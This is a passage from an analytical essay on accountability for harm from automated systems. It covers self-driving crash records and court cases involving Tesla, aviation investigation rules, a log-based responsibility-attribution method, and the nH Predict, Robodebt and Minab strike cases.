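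The order's more serious weakness is that it does not require companies to report how far their cars drive. Twenty crashes would be a good record over 20 million miles but a very poor one over 200,000. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily, but other companies do not, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates. A company with a poor record has little reason to volunteer the figure. NHTSA declined to require it in May 2026, saying the order is meant to give early warning of defects, not to compare companies. California's new rules do require mileage, so comparisons should become easier there.

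Without such data, the public has to rely on companies' own statistics. Tesla's leaders have said that Full Self-Driving is up to ten times safer than a human driver. According to Claims Journal's *Senators Ask for Review of Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' Safety Data* (2026), researchers told Reuters that the company compares its own crashes in which airbags deployed with a national rate that includes much milder crashes. In June, two US senators asked NHTSA whether it had ever requested the underlying data.

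### Aviation's separation of safety from blame

Air accident investigators usually have much better access to the evidence than road regulators do. They take custody of the flight recorders and can usually read them in a government laboratory. They conduct safety investigations, which examine why an accident happened without assigning blame. Under Annex 13 of the Chicago Convention, the treaty on international civil aviation, the only purpose of such an investigation is to prevent further accidents. Investigators are expected to publish a final report within a year if possible.

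In exchange, the rules reserve witness statements and cockpit voice recordings for the safety investigation, unless a designated authority decides that the benefit of releasing them outweighs the likely damage to future investigations. The reasoning is that pilots and engineers will be more honest if their words are unlikely to reach a prosecutor, and that their honesty saves lives.

American law goes further for the NTSB. The board may not release cockpit voice recordings to the public, although it can publish relevant parts of the transcript. Nobody may use its accident reports, including those on road accidents, as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, but its investigators' factual reports are admissible. If Herzberg's family had sued Uber, their lawyers could have used the investigators' facts about the braking delay, but not the board's conclusion that poor risk assessment had contributed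 to her death.

The board also lets companies take part in an investigation and supply experts, provided they do not release information about it without permission. In April 2018 it removed Tesla from the investigation of a fatal crash in Mountain View, California, because the company had released information about the crash. Tesla said it had withdrawn. The arrangement gives investigators expertise they lack, but it also lets the company learn about evidence before the victim's family does.

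Britain's inspectors will follow the aviation model, since under the act their purpose is not to establish blame or liability. Police will have to investigate possible crimes separately.

### Candour and the victims' claims

A court ruling after the Shoreham air crash shows which evidence investigators should share with police and which they should keep confidential. In August 2015 a vintage jet crashed onto a road in southern England during a display, killing 11 people. The pilot survived and spoke to air accident investigators. Police later asked the High Court for his statements and for film from cameras in the cockpit. In 2016 the court released the film but not the statements, because releasing them might make pilots say less to investigators in future. A jury acquitted the pilot of manslaughter in 2019.

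The same distinction makes sense for automated cars. An engineer who fears prosecution may refuse to talk, but a recorder will save the same data whether or not a court can later read it. Withholding the log from victims would therefore do little to encourage candour, and it would deprive them of their best evidence. A company might respond to the risk of lawsuits by designing the recorder to save less, which is a good reason for the law to specify what it must save.

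Protecting what engineers tell inspectors can keep evidence out of court. If an engineer tells an inspector that the team knew a braking delay was dangerous, the family may never hear those words in court. They may still be able to prove the same thing from emails and test results, and they should be able to read the inspector's conclusions. The protection should not cover the company's official reports or the officer who answers on its behalf, because naming an officer would serve no purpose if nothing the officer said could count against them.

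### Judging a regulator's access

Many laws promise that the authorities will have access to the record. Four questions help to show what the promise is worth:

1. Can the regulator take the data directly, or must it ask the company? California's officials had to ask Cruise for the full video and received it 11 days after the crash. A regulator with direct access can copy the recorder at the scene, or already holds a copy that the car sent automatically.
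2. Does it receive raw data or a summary? A federal crash report is a form with a short account written by the company. It is good enough to raise the alarm, but the regulator also needs the entries behind it, and a hash from the time of the crash to check them against.
3. Can it decode the data without the maker? The regulator can find out by taking a log from an undamaged car before approval and asking an independent laboratory to reconstruct the journey. If the laboratory has to telephone the manufacturer, the answer is no.
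4. Are the penalties large enough to matter? American law allows up to $27,874 per violation per day, so a report six months late could cost about $5 million, and a related series of violations could cost at most $139 million. Tesla's revenue in 2025 was about $95 billion, which makes the maximum worth roughly half a day's sales. For a company that size, the power to take its cars off the road is a much stronger threat than a fine.

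## Reconstructing the crash and using the record in court

Even a regulator that can seize and decode the record starts with little more than a list of times, speeds and object labels. To explain a death to a family or a court, investigators must work out from that list what happened, who was in control, and whether anything could have prevented the death.

### From log to explanation

The work falls into six steps:

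1. Authenticate the log. Copy the memory without starting the device, take the copy's hash, and work only on duplicates. If the car lodged a hash with an outside party, compare it with the log.
2. Align the clocks of every device that recorded the crash.
3. Check the log against physical traces, such as the damage and the place where the car came to rest.
4. Establish who had control at each moment.
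5. Replay the decision by running the same software on the recorded sensor data.
6. Test what a different action would have done.

Mayer lists clock drift and differing time bases among the problems that can undermine the interpretation of vehicle data. Suppose a car's log puts a collision at 09:14:32.4, while a shop's security camera shows it at 09:13:58.1. The camera is 34.3 seconds behind the car, so investigators can add that difference to the footage times. They also need a second event that appears in both records, preferably hours earlier, to check whether one clock runs faster than the other. A clock that runs fast by 20 parts per million gains almost two seconds a day.

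Before anyone changes anything in a replay, the replay has to reproduce what the car did. Otherwise it only shows what a similar program might do. This can be difficult with neural networks. *AUDITA* gets exact replays only by fixing the model's weights and random seeds and running one replay at a time on an otherwise idle server, because running several together can change how the computer rounds its sums. Where exact replay is impossible, it repeats the run many times and reports how closely the results match the record.

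### A car that brakes too late

In a hypothetical case, a car travelling at 50 km/h (13.89 m/s) detects a pedestrian 2.5 seconds before hitting her but brakes only for the last second, at 6 m/s². The calculation assumes a level road, a steady speed before braking, brakes that reach full force at once, and a pedestrian who is in the same place whenever the car arrives.

| Question | Calculation | Answer |
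|---|---|---|
| How far away was she at detection? | 13.89 × 1.5 + (13.89 × 1.0 − ½ × 6 × 1.0²) | 31.7 m |
| How fast did the car hit her? | 13.89 − 6 × 1.0 = 7.89 m/s | 28 km/h |
| How much road does the car need to stop? | 13.89² ÷ (2 × 6) | 16.1 m |
| Where would it have stopped if it had braked 0.5 s after detection? | 31.72 − 13.89 × 0.5 − 16.08 | 8.7 m short of her |
| What was the longest delay that would still have avoided her? | (31.72 − 16.08) ÷ 13.89 | 1.13 s |

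The car waited 1.5 seconds, so it braked about 0.37 seconds too late. Whether a court could learn this depends on how often the recorder takes measurements:

| Recording interval | Delay in the log | Range of possible true delays | Was it longer than 1.13 s? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 1 s or 2 s | 0 to 2 s, or 1 to 3 s | Unclear |
| 0.5 seconds | 1.5 s | 1.0 to 2.0 s | Unclear |
| 0.1 seconds | 1.5 s | 1.4 to 1.6 s | Yes |

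Even the fastest rate is no help if the recorder doesn't log when the car detected her, which the European list does not require.

Investigators should also check the figures against measurements at the scene. If the car kept braking at the same rate after the impact, it would have stopped about 5.2 metres further on. But Böhm, Kubjatko and colleagues (2020) warn in *New developments on EDR (Event Data Recorder) for automated vehicles* that the speed in an event data recorder can be 10 percent off during hard braking with anti-lock brakes. If the true impact speed was 10 percent higher, the car would have stopped about 6.3 metres past the impact. Investigators can measure the actual distance, provided that they know where the car hit her and nobody has moved the car to let traffic through.

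Physical traces alone are often much less precise. Böhm and colleagues describe a real crash in which a motorcyclist speeding in a 30 km/h zone collided with a car at a junction. Neither vehicle left marks from before the collision, and the distance the rider was thrown gave his speed only to within about 10 km/h. With a prosecutor's order, investigators secured the car's camera footage, which showed that another vehicle had blocked the driver's view. The researchers recommend comparing such footage with a precise 3D measurement of the scene, which can show whether the car's sensors were measuring distances correctly.

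Whether the car could have avoided the pedestrian depends on assumptions such as how hard it could brake. If it could have braked at 8 m/s², the longest safe delay would rise to 1.42 seconds. If it had braked that hard after its actual delay, it would still have hit her, but at about 16 km/h. The manufacturer would then have to explain why the car braked both late and gently.

She would also have kept walking. If the car had waited 1.2 seconds, just over the limit, it would have reached her path 0.43 seconds later than it did. At normal walking speed she would have been 60 centimetres further on, which might have been enough for the car to miss her. The 1.13-second limit is therefore cautious, because it requires the car to stop rather than just miss her.

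The hardest choice is which standard to judge the car by. A court might excuse a delay of 1.5 seconds if it compared the car with a careful human driver, since an alert person needs roughly that long to react. It probably would not if it considered what the car's own sensors and brakes made possible. The calculation can show that the outcome depends on the standard, but not which standard to use.

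### Who was driving in Katy

On June 19, 2026, a Tesla Model 3 reached the end of a residential street in Katy, Texas, where traffic has to turn right. It went straight and hit a house, killing Martha Avila, 76. The driver told police that the self-driving software was on, according to Fortune (2026).

That was true but incomplete. The NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), a preliminary report, confirms that he had engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised), Tesla's driver-assistance system. But data from the car indicated that he had overridden it by pressing the accelerator pedal to 100 percent. The car was travelling at more than 70 mph in a 30 mph zone when it crashed. A recorder that stored only whether the system was on would have supported his story, so establishing who was in control also requires data on the pedals and steering.

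Tesla had published the same interpretation of the data four days after the crash. Both accounts rely on data from the same car, so a faulty pedal sensor could make both wrong. That makes the NTSB's report somewhat less independent than Covering Katy News implied when it called the report independent confirmation. Security camera footage confirms the car's path, but it cannot show whether the driver pressed the accelerator or a program commanded the speed. Cars normally have two sensors on the accelerator so that a computer can detect when they disagree, and investigators should examine the readings from both.

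The data also cannot show why the driver pressed the pedal. The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home* reports that he told police he had passed out, and that his phone contained a search for "Tesla FSD not aggressive enough". The search suggests he was impatient with the software, but not that he was conscious when the car crashed. An unconscious driver's foot can press a pedal to the floor. Small steering corrections in the last few seconds would weaken his claim that he had passed out, and medical evidence might support it.

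This matters because manslaughter in Texas requires recklessness, and prosecutors charged the driver with it on July 1, two weeks before the NTSB published anything. The board has not yet determined the probable cause, although some headline writers treated the pedal reading as settling it. Even if the driver was fully conscious, Tesla may also have to explain why its software let him accelerate to more than twice the speed limit towards the end of a road.

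### The missing snapshot in Benavides v. Tesla

An earlier case shows that overriding the software does not always clear its maker. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was using Autopilot in a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside it. She died and he suffered severe injuries.

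Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame because he had looked away from the road and his foot was on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's control of the speed. Similar arguments had worked for Tesla before. But Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* points out that the victim in this case was, for the first time, a third party. Judge Beth Bloom let the main design claims go to a jury, holding that jurors could reasonably find Autopilot defective.

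The most important evidence was a "collision snapshot", a package of data showing what the car's cameras had detected. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash* that the car uploaded the snapshot to Tesla immediately after the crash. Tesla's computers confirmed receipt, and the car then automatically marked its own copy for deletion. A manager on the Autopilot team testified that someone at Tesla had probably deleted the copy in the central database at some point.

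About two months after the crash, a police investigator took the car's computers to a Tesla service centre. A technician copied some data onto a thumb drive and told him the data was corrupted. The technician later swore that he had never switched on the Autopilot computer, which held the snapshot. Tesla withdrew that testimony after finding evidence that the computer had transmitted data during the visit. Switching it on could have started a software update and overwritten the files marked for deletion.

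Tesla told the plaintiffs for years that it did not have the snapshot. In October 2024, a hacker working for the plaintiffs opened a copy of the Autopilot computer's memory and within minutes found the data, along with proof that Tesla had received it. Tesla later said in court that the data had been on its servers all along. Its lawyer called the company's handling "clumsy" and denied any impropriety. According to an April 2025 order from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida (2025), Tesla explained that it could find a snapshot by searching its index for the identification number of the car's Autopilot computer or of the trip. That makes the long failure to find this one harder to excuse, although it doesn't prove that anyone hid it.

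The recovered data supported both sides. It showed that the car detected a vehicle about 170 feet ahead and then a pedestrian about 116 feet ahead, while planning a path straight through the parked SUV. At 62 mph, those distances left about 1.9 and 1.3 seconds before impact. A car braking at 8 m/s² needs about 157 feet to stop from that speed, so it would have had to brake almost as soon as it detected the vehicle. When it detected the pedestrian, it could no longer stop in time, but hard braking could have cut the impact speed to about 32 mph.

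Tesla's lawyer told the jury that the data proved McGee would have had time to react if he had been watching. That may well be right, because an attentive driver could have noticed the end of the road before the car detected anything. The plaintiffs' lawyer replied that the car had never warned McGee that the road was ending. Both statements can be true, and the jury divided responsibility.

In August 2025, the jurors found Tesla 33 percent responsible. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports damages of $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate, $23.1 million for Angulo, and $200 million in punitive damages.

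Bloom had not found enough evidence that Tesla withheld the snapshot deliberately, and ordered it only to repay what the plaintiffs had spent on recovering the data. But the jury heard a great deal about the dispute, and Tesla (2025) called this the most serious error of the trial in its post-trial motion. Bloom had ruled that Tesla's handling of the data after the crash could not justify punitive damages, because it had not caused anyone's injuries, but she still let the plaintiffs' lawyers argue that it showed "consciousness of guilt" about the car's defects.

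Tesla has a point, since losing a file in 2019 could not make a car that had already crashed more defective. But if a company hides a record, that is some evidence that it expected the record to hurt it. The strength of that inference depends on the proof that the company hid the record, and the judge had found that proof insufficient here. Tesla's motion quotes the plaintiffs' own expert, who was not on the jury, telling the press that jurors had based the punitive damages on a cover-up.

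Bloom refused to set the verdict aside in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that in July, Florida's attorney general, with those of Alabama and Georgia, asked the appeals court to reverse the verdict or at least reduce the punitive damages to three times the compensation. The punitive damages would then be about $128 million if the court counted only the compensation Tesla itself owes. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which also filed a brief for Tesla, lists the appeal as pending.

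Tesla released its reading of the Katy data in four days. The Key Largo snapshot took five and a half years to emerge, and someone other than Tesla had to find it. Böhm and colleagues warned in 2020 that a manufacturer would probably share data that cleared its system but might claim not to have stored data that revealed a fault. The two cases are consistent with that warning, but they don't prove that Tesla behaves this way.

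### When the record is missing

Courts can penalize a party that loses or withholds evidence. In American federal courts, the rule on lost electronic data applies when a party should have kept the data for a lawsuit, lost it by failing to take reasonable steps to preserve it, and the data can't be replaced. The judge may order measures necessary to undo the harm to the other side. But the judge can tell jurors to assume the data was unfavorable to the party that lost it, or decide the whole case against that party, only if it intended to deprive the other side of the data.

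Intent is hard to prove against a large company, where one employee may delete a file and another may honestly report that it does not exist. It is easier to prove when a company ignores a direct order. In a different fatal case, a Florida state judge ruled in October 2025 that Tesla had acted "willfully or with contumacious and deliberate disregard" of two 2023 orders to hand over documents. CleanTechnica (2025) reports that the company produced 123,000 pages four days before the sanctions hearing began. The judge cited a Florida rule that lets courts treat disputed facts as proven against a party that disobeys.

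The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, makes intent much less important. It covers products that companies put on the market or into service after December 9, 2026, while older cars stay under the 1985 rules. It treats software as a product, so an injured person can claim against the driving system's developer as well as the carmaker.

A claimant still has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. But if she presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence that it has, while protecting trade secrets. The court can also require the company to present that evidence in an understandable form. The directive then allows several presumptions, all of which the company can try to rebut:

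| If | The court presumes |
|---|---|
| The company fails to disclose relevant evidence it has | The product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction during ordinary use caused the harm | The product was defective |
| The product was defective and the harm is typical of such a defect | The defect caused the harm |
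| The case is excessively difficult to prove for technical reasons, even after disclosure, but the claimant shows that a defect or its causal role is likely | Whichever of these she can't prove |

Under these rules, failing to disclose the snapshot in a case like Benavides could be enough, whether the company had hidden it or lost track of it, because the data was on the company's servers. If the manufacturer of the car that braked too late refused to release its detection data, the court would presume that the car was defective, and the manufacturer would have great difficulty rebutting that without the same data.

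The rules are weaker when no record exists. A company can't disclose data that burned with the car or that the recorder never saved. The family might argue that the car didn't meet a mandatory recording requirement, but the company could reply that recorders are meant to explain collisions, not prevent them. The family would then have to rely on an obvious malfunction or technical difficulty. A crash into a visible pedestrian in clear weather might satisfy either condition, but a crash at night in heavy rain might not.

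A court can examine how software works without making it public. In 2022 an Australian court fined the travel website Trivago A$44.7 million for misleading customers about hotel prices. The Next Web's *When self-driving cars crash, who's responsible?* (2022) describes how the court set disclosure rules that protected the company's ranking algorithm. Experts for both sides explained how the algorithm worked, and even without full access, the regulator's expert showed that it did not consistently favour the best price. The process was probably expensive, and that is a good reason to require companies to document their systems beforehand.

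### What Horizon teaches about trusting a log

A court can also trust the record too much. From 1999 the British Post Office used Horizon, an accounting program supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. When Horizon showed money missing, the Post Office demanded it from the sub-postmasters who ran the branches and prosecuted many of them. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon's figures.

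Until 2000, English prosecutors who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer was working properly. Parliament repealed that requirement because it seemed burdensome and outdated. Courts then presumed that a computer was working unless there was evidence to the contrary, but the Post Office and Fujitsu held most of the evidence of Horizon's faults. In 2010 a jury convicted Seema Misra, who ran a Post Office branch in Surrey, of stealing about £74,000, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant. Her lawyers had repeatedly asked for more of the system's records.

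In 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could create false shortfalls, and that Fujitsu's staff could change a branch's accounts remotely without the sub-postmaster knowing. The Court of Appeal cleared Misra in 2021, and Parliament overturned most of the remaining convictions in 2024. The British government began to reconsider the presumption about computers in 2025.

A tamper-evident log would have helped expose the remote changes, but not the bugs. If the software calculated a false shortfall, or a sensor detected a foot on the pedal when there was none, the false entry would still have a valid hash.

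Drivers could end up in the same position as the sub-postmasters. If a car accelerates by itself, its log might still show the pedal at 100 percent. The manufacturer might say the log is reliable, and a jury might believe it over a frightened driver's memory. Most such logs will be right, since drivers do press the wrong pedal, and it would be absurd to acquit everyone who blames the car. But whoever relies on the log should first have to disclose the known faults in that software version, the recorder's test results, and any similar complaints from other owners. The defence should also be able to test the sensor before anyone scraps the car.

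### Several automated systems at once

Responsibility is harder to trace when several automated systems contribute to the harm. For example, a remote assistance program may advise a car, or a planning model may direct warehouse robots from five manufacturers. *AUDITA* assigns responsibility in such cases by following the citations in its signed messages.

Someone first defines the bad outcome, such as a robot coming too close to a worker. The method traces back every message that led to it and discards commands whose effects never reached the outcome. It then looks for the smallest set of remaining messages whose removal would have prevented the harm, and reruns the incident to confirm this. Each message in the set receives a degree of responsibility:

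ρ = 1 ÷ (|X| + |W|)

Here |X| is the number of messages in the set, and |W| is the number of other messages the analysis must hold fixed for removing the set to make a difference.

Suppose two controllers each order a robotic arm to swing while a worker is reaching into the machine, and either order alone would have injured the worker. Removing one order changes nothing, so a method that tests one message at a time would clear both controllers. *AUDITA* removes both orders together, so |X| is 2, |W| is 0, and each controller gets a degree of one half. If a safety lock had blocked one of the orders, the controller that sent it would get zero and the other would get one. A court could not use these degrees directly to divide the damages, because they need not add up to one. For example, if either of two systems could have prevented the harm alone, both get one.

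The method can also count a failure to act as a cause, for instance when a supervising system never sends a stop command. Finally, it checks whether each system broke a duty registered in advance. It treats a system as culpable only if it broke such a duty and the breach made a difference to the outcome.

In 74 simulated incidents, a robot hit a worker during maintenance because nobody had sent the required halt, although every command the robot received was proper. *AUDITA* attributed all 74 to the missing halt, while the method that removes one message at a time attributed them all to the robot that moved. In 300 simulated accidents where nobody was at fault, *AUDITA* assigned no blame. Language models given the same incidents named a culprit in every run, even though the prompt offered "NONE" as an answer, which is a strong reason not to let them decide who caused a crash.

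*AUDITA* matched the correct answer in all five types of incident in its main benchmark, which drew on 42 public reports of robot accidents. The correct answers follow from the same theory of causation that the method uses, so the perfect score shows that the method calculates what it is meant to, but not that a judge would agree with the result. In a messier test, the method assigned responsibility for mistakes that teams of language models made when solving school mathematics problems. Its error was 0.159, compared with 0.223 for the best rival method and 0.589 for a language model acting as judge. However, that rival method did better than *AUDITA* with the smallest model tested.

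The researchers also tried to frame innocent systems. Forged messages worked in all 450 attempts against an unsigned log and in none against the signed one. A dishonest insider with a valid key could still arrange for harm to follow whenever an innocent system acted. In 600 trials, this always made the innocent system a real cause of the harm, but the method never found it culpable, because it had broken no duty.

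All this evidence comes from simulations, and the method requires rerunning the incident. On ordinary logs that could not be rerun, it was no better than language models at identifying the responsible system. Computing time doubles with each additional suspect message and reaches about a second at eight. The method also cannot account for communication outside the signed record. When the researchers moved 31 percent of the coordination outside that record, the method missed some of the responsibility but did not assign it to any innocent party.

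The results also depend heavily on the registered duties. When the researchers kept the facts the same and changed only the standard of conduct, the finding of who was culpable changed in 69.8 percent of cases. If companies write their own duties, each can define them so narrowly that its system never breaches one. Regulators should therefore approve the duties before the systems go into use, when nobody yet knows whom they will favour.

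## Applying the scheme in medicine, public benefits and military strikes

Harm from an automated decision can be harder to notice than a car crash. When an insurer stops paying for a patient's care or a welfare agency sends out a false debt notice, no sensor detects an impact, and the people harmed may never learn that software was involved. Someone still has to answer for the harm, and that requires a party named in advance, a trustworthy record, somebody with the power to demand that record, and consequences.

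### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

In spring 2022, Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped, so his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate sued the parent company, UnitedHealth, in November 2023. Potter (2026), a longstanding critic of the insurance industry, follows the case in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*.

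Lokken had Medicare Advantage, a version of America's public insurance for older people that private companies run. The lawsuit concerns nH Predict, a program from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth. The program compares a patient with about six million others in a database and forecasts how many days of care the patient should need.

UnitedHealth says the forecast is only a guide and that doctors make any decision to refuse cover. But Potter reports that naviHealth's internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1 percent of the forecast, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. For a patient with a 20-day forecast, 1 percent is less than five hours. If managers enforced the target, the forecast had largely determined the decision before a doctor saw the file. Cigna, another large insurer, faces a separate suit over a system that allegedly let its doctors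 deny claims in batches, at about one a second.

The company had a record, including the forecasts and its staff's notes, but patients and their doctors couldn't make the company hand it over. The complaint alleges that when they asked for the nH Predict report, employees refused and called it proprietary. A patient could appeal, but an appeal decides only that person's cover and doesn't examine how the program treats everyone else.

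The complaint also alleges that about 90 percent of appeals succeeded but only about 0.2 percent of patients appealed. The first figure covers only denials that were appealed, though news reports often call it an error rate. At those rates, out of 100,000 patients denied, 200 would appeal and 180 would win. The other 99,800 denials might nearly all be wrong or nearly all be right. We can't tell from the appeals, because people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal.

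The figures do show that insurers faced weak consequences for wrongly refusing care. If patients appeal and win at those rates, an insurer that wrongly refuses care worth $10,000 can expect to pay back $18 on average. According to Potter, patients appealed about 12 percent of the 3.2 million denials across all Medicare Advantage insurers in 2023, and won more than 80 percent of the time. Even at that higher appeal rate, about 2.8 million denials went unchallenged.

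In February 2025 the judge dismissed five of the seven claims, mainly because federal Medicare law overrides state law, but let two contract claims continue. Those two claims rest on UnitedHealth's plan documents, which told members that clinical staff and physicians would make these decisions. The court has since made the company turn over internal information, the kind of evidence that crash investigators expect within weeks but that took the family's lawyers years to get. As of late September 2026 the case was still going, and the allegations about the program remained unproven.

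### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme calculated welfare debts using arithmetic, without artificial intelligence. From 2015 the Department of Human Services compared the income that welfare recipients had reported each fortnight with annual figures from the tax office. If the two didn't match and the recipient didn't explain the difference, the software spread the annual income evenly over the year and calculated a debt from the average.

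Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in six months of work and then spent six months on unemployment benefit, correctly reporting no income. Her earnings average A$1,000 a fortnight over the full year. Under the 2016 rules, that income would have reduced her fortnightly benefit of about A$529 by about A$523. Over 13 fortnights, the software would calculate a debt of roughly A$6,800, although she owed nothing.

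Staff had previously checked about 20,000 such discrepancies a year, while the automated scheme produced about that many notices a week. The department also no longer established that a debt existed before demanding the money, so recipients had to disprove it, sometimes with payslips that were years old.

The Federal Court found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. A royal commission led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, reported in July 2023 that the scheme had saved about A$406 million and cost about A$971 million, including the cost of undoing it. Two mothers told the commission about sons who had killed themselves after the department pursued them for debts.

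The government had a record of the legal problem all along. In 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services had advised that averaging was inconsistent with the law. In 2017 a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled that an average could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal, and because the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, other recipients had no way to learn of the ruling. As with the American insurers, people could win their own cases without stopping the practice.

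The royal commission could compel documents and testimony, and it named the people it held responsible. It found that Scott Morrison, the social services minister when the scheme began and later prime minister, had "allowed Cabinet to be misled" about whether the scheme needed new legislation. It also found that Kathryn Campbell, who ran the Department of Human Services, had kept quiet about the misleading proposal and later did nothing of substance when she learned of the legal problem, and that another minister, Alan Tudge, had abused his power by giving journalists information about recipients to discourage criticism. Morrison rejected the findings against him.

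The inquiry explained more than most public inquiries into automated systems, so the unmet condition was consequences, at least for individuals. In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had breached its code of conduct 97 times. Campbell was one of them, but she had already left, and the commission could not penalise former staff. The national anti-corruption body first declined to investigate the six people Holmes had referred to it, then reversed that decision in February 2025 after an outside review. Taxpayers bore most of the cost. The government settled a class action for about A$1.8 billion, mostly in refunds and cancelled debts, and agreed in September 2025 to pay another A$475 million in compensation.

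### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports 156 dead, including 120 children. Iranian officials say that more than 175 children and teachers died.

The building was part of a neighbouring base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard before it was fenced off and turned into a school, according to an Associated Press assessment in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites a Los Angeles Times report that an American analyst noticed the change in 2019. The analyst recorded it in a tool that was not linked to the military's official target database, and nobody updated the database.

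A second safeguard also failed. The Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts about outdated intelligence, and three sources told CNN that officials, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated warnings to recheck it (The New Arab, *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, 2026). As with a car's takeover demand, investigators need to know who saw each warning and when, and who decided to carry on.

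The role of AI is in dispute. The American military was using the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. Maven combines satellite images, radar signals and other intelligence into one picture, identifies the unit best placed to strike a target, and proposes how to carry out the strike, according to Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Air Force Times reported that more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon in March whether Maven had identified the school as a target.

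Officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error in the Iran school strike, which they attributed to ordinary human failure. Gizmodo, summarising the Times's reporting, says the Defense Intelligence Agency had labelled the school as a target and passed it to Central Command, which ran the war. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike, sources say* also attributes the error to people. But Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports that Pentagon investigators listed reliance on AI-assisted targeting among the causes. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

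Accounts also conflict on the role of Claude, the Anthropic model then built into Maven. The Decoder writes that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, while The New York Times says it helped identify points of interest but did not directly create targets. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, and said that a human makes the final decision.

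These accounts may be compatible, since an old database entry could have caused the mistake and fast software could have left people too little time to catch it. Hitting 1,000 targets in 24 hours means an average of one every 86 seconds, although many teams were working at once and some targets had been on file for years. An Israeli intelligence source who reviewed targets that another AI system had identified in Gaza described spending 20 seconds on each and being little more than "a stamp of approval". The remark appears in *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), an investigation by Airwars, a group that tracks civilian casualties.

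Airwars writes mainly about the earlier death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student killed by an American strike in Iraq in February 2024. A senior official had said that machine learning helped to find targets for that night's 85 strikes. Asked about al-Rawi, the military first said that nothing indicated AI had been involved, then said it had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of the 85. If that is true, its records were inadequate. The military may have kept better logs two years later, but outsiders can't check.

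For Minab, the clearest failure is that nobody outside the government has been able to make it explain the strike. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that an initial military inquiry had found by early March that American forces were probably responsible. President Trump said in June, "I don't think it was us." In July more than two dozen senators demanded an unclassified account, and the Pentagon replied that its investigation was continuing. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), a hostile article relaying a Bloomberg story, says that by October the report had been all but finished for months. Advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had reportedly told staff to hold it until after the November 3 elections. More than three weeks after the elections, O'Connor wrote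 that the Pentagon had still not released it.

### Command responsibility

The law of command responsibility is narrower than its name suggests. It makes a military commander criminally liable only for a subordinate's crime that the commander knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish. The Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, also requires that the commander had effective control over the forces and that the crime resulted from a failure to control them properly.

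A decision log could help to prove what the commander knew. A commander who had a list of dismissed warnings on screen could hardly deny knowing about them. But command responsibility applies only if a subordinate committed a crime. Deliberately attacking civilians is a war crime, but a subordinate who attacks a school in the honest belief that it is a naval building generally hasn't committed one. Some international judges have accepted recklessness as enough for the crime of attacking civilians, but the Rome Statute normally requires intent and knowledge, and neither the United States nor Iran has joined the International Criminal Court.

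Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, thinks the high bar for war crimes is right but objects that nobody answers for accidents that fall short of it. A state is responsible only for a wrongful act, and neither international nor American law gives civilians a remedy for accidental harm. Military contractors are also protected from product liability. Crootof wants a separate system that would compensate victims and investigate accidents without proof of a crime. Such a system would suit automated targeting well, because the typical failure there is a mistake to which many people contributed. Even after an accident, a state could be found to have breached its duty to take feasible precautions, such as checking that a target is military, but somebody would have to prove what it had checked.

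Armies also use "command responsibility" in a broader sense, in which a commander answers for everything the unit does or fails to do and can lose the command without having committed a crime. This broader sense is much closer to answerability and also guards against a moral crumple zone, in which an analyst who failed to update a database takes the blame for a system that never passed on the correction.

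### Who can question a secret decision

Because records of military strikes are secret, the people with the strongest claim to an answer can't demand one. A bereaved family in Minab can't obtain the target file, and American law bars most damages claims over combat. Members of Congress can ask for classified briefings but can't freely repeat what they hear. Most of the people with access to all the records work for the organisation that launched the missile.

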